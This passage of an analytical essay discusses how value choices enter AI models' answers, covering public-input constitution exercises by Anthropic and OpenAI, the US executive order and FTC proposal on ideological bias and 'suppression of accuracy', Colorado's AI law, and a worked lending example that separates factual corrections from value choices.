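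The most serious objection, which John himself raises, is that scientists might have very little left to say. An assistant that asserted only what is at least 99 percent certain could call the 600 lowest-risk pairs safe, but it could not call any pair dangerous. It would give no verdict on the other 400, which include 45 of the 48 dangerous pairs. John suggests that scientists could share less certain results through unofficial channels. The assistant might similarly refer patients to a pharmacist. Boulicault and Schroeder doubt that the public would distinguish official from unofficial statements, and a pharmacist who had to deal with 400 of every 1,000 pairs might not find the assistant useful.

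Boulicault and Schroeder suggest combining the two proposals. Scientists would use high fixed standards when little depends on the answer, as with the discovery of another moon of Jupiter, and the public's standards when a lot depends on it, as with a possibly lethal toxin. For cases in between, using the same approach as other scientists matters more than which approach they use. Somebody has to sort the questions, but Boulicault and Schroeder are hopeful that this can be done because US ethics boards already sort studies into three levels of review, usually without disagreement. Most questions about dangerous drug interactions would fall under the public's standards, so the company could not settle its dispute by pointing to a professional rule.

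### Fair terms for people who disagree

The philosopher Iason Gabriel addressed the same problem for AI in 2020. He argued that developers need to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than discover the one true morality. He considered three ways to find them. One is to look for principles that many moral traditions already share, such as basic human rights. Another is to ask what principles people would choose behind John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, where they don't know their own place in society. The last is to combine individual preferences, for example by voting.

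Agreement on human rights would rule out an assistant that gave one ethnic group less careful advice, but it would not decide between 5 and 20 percent. The veil of ignorance offers more guidance, because a person who did not know whether she would be a healthy adult, a patient with a bleeding disorder or a child on the school bus would have reason to want adjustable warnings, with strict limits on risks to others. But two people behind the veil could still choose different defaults if one were more cautious than the other. Voting would produce a number, but the patient could again be outvoted.

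*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the written principles for a national model should record such disagreements, using Denmark as its example. A deliberating body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would contain a main version and one or more minority versions, each with its supporters' reasons. For the health assistant, the main version might use 5 percent, and the minority versions 1 and 20 percent. The model could use the main version as its default and offer the others as settings, or refer the question to a person.

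A disagreement would count as contested only if it persisted after informed discussion, belonged to a group rather than scattered individuals, and concerned values rather than facts that evidence could settle. To apply the last condition, the body must separate epistemic corrections from value choices before anyone votes. This is easy when people dispute whether one pair's risk is 8 percent, but harder when they dispute whether moderate interactions count as dangerous.

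Beltoft and colleagues admit that whoever designs the procedure makes value choices that the public has not yet authorized. Results in their computer simulation also depended heavily on who was appointed to the deliberating body. The written principles stayed stable even when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned members held three quarters of the seats.

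### What happened when companies asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 US adults took part, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform for public deliberation, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. The organizers then consolidated the submissions into a constitution they could use for training.

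Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model performed equally well on ordinary tasks and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. So public input need not make a model less capable, though the finding about bias depends on what the tests count as biased. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the method is a form of majority rule, so the chosen principles govern the model even when its user voted against them, a problem that better scores would not solve.

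OpenAI ran a larger international exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on which people might disagree, and explained the rankings. A model then ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which it had not asked participants to comment on directly.

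The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent is weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it seems, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

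OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, using both a researcher's judgment and an automated system. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Model Spec, and that proposals about the Spec's highest-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted. It never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI opened its announcement by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone, but it chose the questions and made the final decisions.

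OpenAI had some good reasons to do so. A person who ranks four answers to one political question cannot see what would happen if a model gave the winning answer to millions of voters. OpenAI's reviewers considered this danger, along with safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these counted, so they cannot tell whether a preference was unsafe or merely inconvenient.

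*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows how combining many people's answers can affect minority views. Participants also rated and wrote criteria for good answers. After cleaning, the full collection held about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. A condensed version kept at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should stick to economics, and another was that it should explain the Islamic context. The condensed version left out both and included a criterion that the model should mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

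The researchers then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the answer that the criteria scored higher a little over 60 percent of the time, while the group's combined ranking matched the scores in about 75 percent of comparisons. The criteria therefore predicted the group's preferences better than individuals' preferences. OpenAI published the criteria for others to study and stated that they represent the participants' views, not the company's.

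Anthropic has also consulted selected groups instead of the general public. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform Claude's constitution. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led researchers to test a tool that gave Claude a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude behaved badly less often on several internal tests. The company does not yet know whether the improvement came from the reminder itself or from pausing to read it. A good idea can improve a model regardless of who has the right to choose the model's values, but these groups gained no power to approve or reject the constitution.

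Beltoft and colleagues distinguish such arrangements using a scale that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. At the bottom, officials stage participation to justify decisions they have already made. In the middle, they inform and consult citizens without having to follow their advice. At the top, citizens share or control the decision. By this measure, OpenAI's exercise and Anthropic's discussions were consultation. The 2023 experiment went further because the rules for one experimental model came from participants' submissions, but it did not give the public lasting control. In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues thank outside reviewers for their feedback, and the first pages do not mention a public vote.

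### The company's own interests

In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) note that employees of AI companies write most AI constitutions, with some outside consultation. They suggest that provisions found in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, such as caution about medical advice, may come less from a vision of a good model than from fear of lawsuits or the need to sell a useful product.

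The imaginary company's 1 percent level has the same origin. The company can fairly claim a stake in the decision because it will have to pay if a patient comes to harm. But what it pays is a poor measure of the harm to patients. It may pay for a hemorrhage that it failed to warn about, while a patient who has a stroke after one of the 355 needless warnings will probably never trace the stroke to the assistant. A company that earned money from frequent use might err in the other direction and choose 30 percent, because warnings drive people away.

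Schroeder considers protection against such choices an advantage of using public values. His example is tobacco companies, which kept calling the link between smoking and lung cancer unproven as the evidence grew. They were using a standard of proof far stricter than the public would have wanted. Even without knowing the public's exact standard, people could tell that the companies' standard was outside any plausible range. A rough survey of patients could likewise show that hardly anyone wants the assistant to warn at 1 percent.

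*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* criticizes Anthropic's constitution on broader grounds. The constitution ranks Anthropic above the businesses and people who use Claude, so Anthropic decides. The article adds that a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. A fair reply is that critics can dispute a published rule more easily than a preference hidden in training data. But as McMullan and Frazier observe, no independent body rules on disputes about what these documents mean. If a patient complains that the assistant's warning level serves the company's lawyers, the company itself decides whether she is right.

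## United States rules that separate accuracy from ideology

Since July 2025, the US federal government has tried to overrule companies' decisions about their models with rules that protect accurate answers and restrict ideological ones. The rules assume that people can tell the two apart, so applying them tests whether epistemic corrections can be separated from value choices in practice.

### What federal agencies may buy

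The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23 as Executive Order 14319, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that it does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

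The order's three examples of bias involve different complaints. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for images. If the users wanted historical pictures, this was a factual error, and evidence alone would justify fixing it. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The refusal stated nothing false, so the complaint is about unequal treatment. In the last example, a model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would reject that answer because they think preventing a catastrophe matters more than how someone is addressed, which is a value judgment.

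In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Office of Management and Budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. Agencies must request four things from anyone who offers them a language model: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

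An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about training and testing. It can request:

- what the developer did in training that affects how factual the answers are
- what the system prompt tells the model to do when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- which kinds of output the filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired political prompts of the kind Anthropic uses
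- any changes the vendor made to comply with rules from a government other than the federal one, which would include a US state

Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract. Under the order, a vendor that has had a reasonable period to fix the problem must then pay the cost of removing the model. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

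The order also requires the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt. A vendor may therefore be able to keep a disputed value choice by disclosing it. The order applies only to government purchases and says the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private marketplace.

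### The Trade Commission's argument

Five months later, the administration turned to that marketplace. Executive Order 14365, signed on the same day as Vought's memorandum, gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides certain state laws. The order describes these as laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC released its proposal on July 1, 2026, more than three months late, after a 2–0 vote.

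The proposal's legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that, since 1984, the FTC has considered a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The proposal applies this test to the goals developers give their models.

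According to the FTC, AI companies have led consumers to believe that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Its evidence includes advertising that describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's Grok as "truth-seeking". It also cites a figure that more than 90 percent of users do not check AI answers further. If a company secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal while advertising accuracy, the FTC argues, it may be deceiving these users. The main example is a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists two more of the FTC's examples: building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.

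Ordinary false answers, or hallucinations, do not in themselves count as deception under the proposal, because they come from technical limits rather than from a decision to pursue another goal. The treatment of safety measures is less clear, because the proposal does not define exactly where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins, PPC Land reports. Refusing to explain how to make a poison serves a goal other than accuracy. But many developers announce such refusals, and most users probably expect them, so the FTC would find it hard to call them deceptive under its own test.

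Companies can also avoid deception by disclosing that they put other objectives ahead of those consumers asked for or would expect. The FTC's summary, reposted as *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), requires this disclosure to be clear. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The further a model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

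The FTC singles out Colorado, whose legislature passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination" in 2024. xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. In May, Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the new law as a lighter framework that focuses on disclosure. The FTC contends that the new law still raises many of the same concerns, because a company that fears liability for unequal results might distort accurate outputs without telling anyone. Obeying the state law would then be no defense, and federal law would override state law wherever the two conflict.

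The Federal Register published the proposal on July 7 as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with comments due by July 31. The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC reads existing law. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the one real example is an ordinary case about a company that exaggerated what its product could do.

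### The case for the rules

A user cannot discover a hidden goal by reading one answer. If developers had trained a health assistant to understate a drug's risks for some political reason, a patient would see only a confident statement. She would have no reason to check it, and the developers would know that. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, calls the integrity of AI systems a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. The FTC's remedy is fairly mild, since a company may pursue any lawful goal if it discloses the goal clearly.

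In comments published by the group TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) thinks the FTC goes beyond its established policy on deception, but he calls the distinction between deliberate steering and hallucination a sensible limit that the agency should keep and expand.

The administration also makes an argument about fairness. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that it would no longer pursue *disparate-impact* claims, which hold a business liable for unequal results between groups even without evidence that anyone intended to discriminate. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that such liability "pushes businesses to make race-based decisions in order to avoid liability". If he is right, a state law that penalizes unequal results could cause the discrimination it is meant to prevent.

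Others support the challenge to state laws for practical reasons. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states. Developers generally cannot build fifty versions of one model, so the strictest large state can set the rule for the whole country. Purnell and Thierer want Congress to create a national framework. NetChoice, a technology trade group, wants the FTC to discourage states from adding rules and to distinguish the laboratory that trains a model from the small firm that builds a product on it.

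### Objections to the proposal

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 19 other states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC to drop the proposal. They argue that it wrongly treats an unadjusted model as neutral, when "AI outputs are not inherently neutral". They say training data, users' information and developers' instructions all introduce biases, intended or not, and responsible companies correct for them. They cite a genetics tool that works less well for non-white patients because most of its data came from people of one race. They also think consumers assume that a product complies with the law, so a company that adjusts its model to avoid illegal discrimination is doing what consumers expect.

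In their comment, they describe each legal obligation as a value judgment that legislatures have made through the democratic process. They also write that none of the resulting changes makes a model less accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Some changes do make a model less accurate, depending on what the developers alter.

Civil liberties groups object mainly to the government's role. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would declare that newspapers promise the truth, and any paper that put an undisclosed ideology first would have to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups think nobody would accept this as consumer protection, and they say a future FTC could use the same power against what a model tells people about climate science or vaccines. They think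 the disclaimer makes matters worse because it forces a company to declare that its values conflict with accuracy.

The groups do support disclosure of plain facts, such as training sources or an existing system prompt. They also accept that the FTC may punish specific false claims about a product, as it did when one company claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. But a company that runs a false advertisement usually has to stop running it, whereas the proposal would make the company rebuild its product to match the FTC's reading of the advertisement. The groups also point out that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect, and that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises that buyers can choose between.

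R Street shares this worry, although it dislikes state rules. Purnell and Thierer warn that the FTC is opening a "Pandora's Box". They argue that it should act against state burdens on interstate commerce without policing the content of algorithms' output. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI making its model less flattering. OpenAI changed how the model presented information based on what it believed served its customers best, which Cato calls "a subjective editorial decision". That description fits changing the tone of the answers better than correcting any false statements in them.

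### Whether "accurate output" has a baseline

The FTC's phrase "suppression of accuracy" suggests that an accurate answer exists first and someone then suppresses it. The most obvious candidate for that first answer is the raw model's output, before post-training. As Public Knowledge and its partners explain, a raw model is accurate only in that it matches the patterns of language in its training text. If 30 percent of the texts about an herbal remedy wrongly say it is safe to take with warfarin, a raw model that matched them perfectly would repeat the mistake about 30 percent of the time. An overseer who trained the model to stop making this mistake would alter its original output and make it more accurate.

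Individual facts provide a better baseline. Whether two medicines interact dangerously does not depend on the training text or on anyone's preferences. Public Knowledge and its partners agree that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but they argue that accuracy does not apply to a model's behavior as a whole, just as it does not apply to a search engine's ranking.

But a model's answer also depends on its acceptance threshold, and its error rate depends on how people mark incomplete answers, so neither has a baseline until someone chooses the threshold and the marking rule. The FTC partly recognizes this, since it accepts that companies have to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance.

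A defender of the FTC could reply that its theory does not require a neutral model, because it compares what a company promised with what the company was trying to do. This works well when a developer secretly falsifies history, but less well when two developers both aim for accuracy and choose different thresholds, since users cannot tell from "the best output possible" which threshold to expect.

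The exemption for hallucinations has the same weakness. Developers partly control how often a model states falsehoods, because they can raise or lower its threshold for answering. If a company quietly set a low threshold to make its assistant seem more helpful, that would be a design decision, but the extra errors would look like technical failures. The attorneys general warn in a footnote that hallucinations may come to depend on developers' choices as the technology improves.

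### A lender and two groups of applicants

An anti-discrimination adjustment can correct an error or alter an accurate output, depending on which part of the system it changes. Suppose a bank uses a program to estimate how likely applicants are to repay a loan. The bank considers a default four times as bad as a repaid loan is good, so it approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent.

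Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 600 people have a 90 percent chance of repaying and 400 have a 70 percent chance. In group B, 400 have a 90 percent chance and 600 have a 70 percent chance. The program learned from records that leave out rent payments, and it wrongly gives 200 of the applicants in group B who have a 90 percent chance a 70 percent chance instead. The table shows the expected results of three policies, counting each repaid loan as 1 and each default as −4.

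| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Repaid | Defaults | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 600 | 200 | 720 | 80 | 400 |
| Rent records added | 600 | 400 | 900 | 100 | **500** |
| Equal approval rates | 600 | 600 | 1,040 | 160 | 400 |

Adding the rent records is an epistemic correction. The bank could confirm the original mistake by lending to a random sample of the people it had rejected, since 75 percent of those in group B would repay, not the predicted 70. The correction doubles group B's approvals and also earns the bank more. Even if the bank looked for the mistake only because it feared a discrimination suit, the evidence justifies the new estimates. The example supports the attorneys general and the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, which rejects the idea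 that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

After the correction, the bank still approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. It could close this gap by approving another 200 people from group B who each have a 70 percent chance of repaying. On average, 140 would repay and 60 would default. This is a value choice, because the bank gives up money for equal access and treats people with the same estimated risk differently. It would still reject the 400 applicants in group A with a 70 percent chance. If the groups are racial, this is the kind of decision Ferguson objects to, but the bank would make it knowingly and without changing any estimate.

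The program's developers could produce the same 600 approvals by changing the estimates, so that the program reports a 90 percent chance of repayment for those 200 people when the evidence supports 70. Only about 83 percent of the 600 people in group B rated at 90 percent would then repay. The FTC's theory fits this case because the developers would be giving the bank a false number to get a result they wanted. The loans and defaults would be the same as under an honest policy of equal approval, so an investigator could not tell the two apart from the last row of the table and would have to compare the reported chances with how often people repay.

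The size of the gap also depends on the bank's values. If the bank considered a default only twice as bad as a repaid loan is good, its threshold would fall to about 67 percent. It would then approve all 2,000 applicants, and there would be no gap.

In some real cases, the adjustment does not change any estimate. The attorneys general mention iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal suit over a hiring tool that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. Removing an age limit does not change any estimate of an applicant's ability to teach.

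Colorado's law would conflict with a ban on deception if it required developers to report the false 90 percent. Public Knowledge and its partners reply that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. The International Center for Law & Economics also finds that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to obey the FTC Act. Sayyed sees a further problem with the FTC's remedy, because if disclosure prevents deception, a company can adjust its model for Colorado, tell its customers and comply with both state and federal law.

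### Which rules survive

None of the philosophers discussed these rules, but their arguments support different parts of them. Jeffrey's view fits the truth-seeking principle best if "accurate" means that a model reports the probabilities the evidence supports. He could accept both a federal rule against the false 90 percent, which concerns the estimate, and a state rule about whom banks must serve, which concerns the decision. On his view, the federal principle conflicts with Colorado's law much less than supposed.

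Rudner's argument shows that the truth-seeking principle is incomplete but does not refute it. The order requires a model to admit uncertainty but does not state how much uncertainty is too much, so each developer has to decide. That decision is a value choice, but it need not be partisan, so the neutrality principle may permit it. The part of the rules that best addresses Rudner's concern allows agencies to ask how a system prompt handles incomplete information. He would have reason to make that question compulsory and to ask how the vendor weighed wrong answers against missing ones.

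Douglas's rule prohibits the conduct in the FTC's main example. A developer who changes a historical fact because the truth seems unjust is using a value as if it were evidence. But her rule covers every kind of value, while the FTC (2026) asked the public specifically about the subversion of AI "for ideological ends". A company that hid a painkiller's risks would break Douglas's rule whether it did so to please a sponsor or to serve a political cause. So would an agency that pressed a vendor to remove a well-supported finding because it sounded like DEI.

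The neutrality principle is hardest to apply to Alexandrova's mixed claims. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that count as DEI when developers build them into a model. Researchers can test whether employers respond differently to identical applications under different names, and the truth-seeking principle requires a model to report what they found. Whether such a pattern should be called "systemic racism" depends partly on a moral and political view. A vendor could satisfy both principles by having its model report the findings without using the term, but leaving out the findings would violate the truth-seeking principle.

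The attorneys general's appeal to democracy resembles Schroeder's view that when some set of values has to prevail, it should be the public's. A legislature has a better claim than a lender's software supplier to decide how much the lender should give up for equal access. Federal officials can also say that voters elected the president who signed the orders. But Public Knowledge and its partners would oppose letting a state or the federal government choose the opinions a private model expresses, even with voters' support. Their objection is much weaker against rules about whom a bank may turn away than against rules about what a chatbot tells its users.
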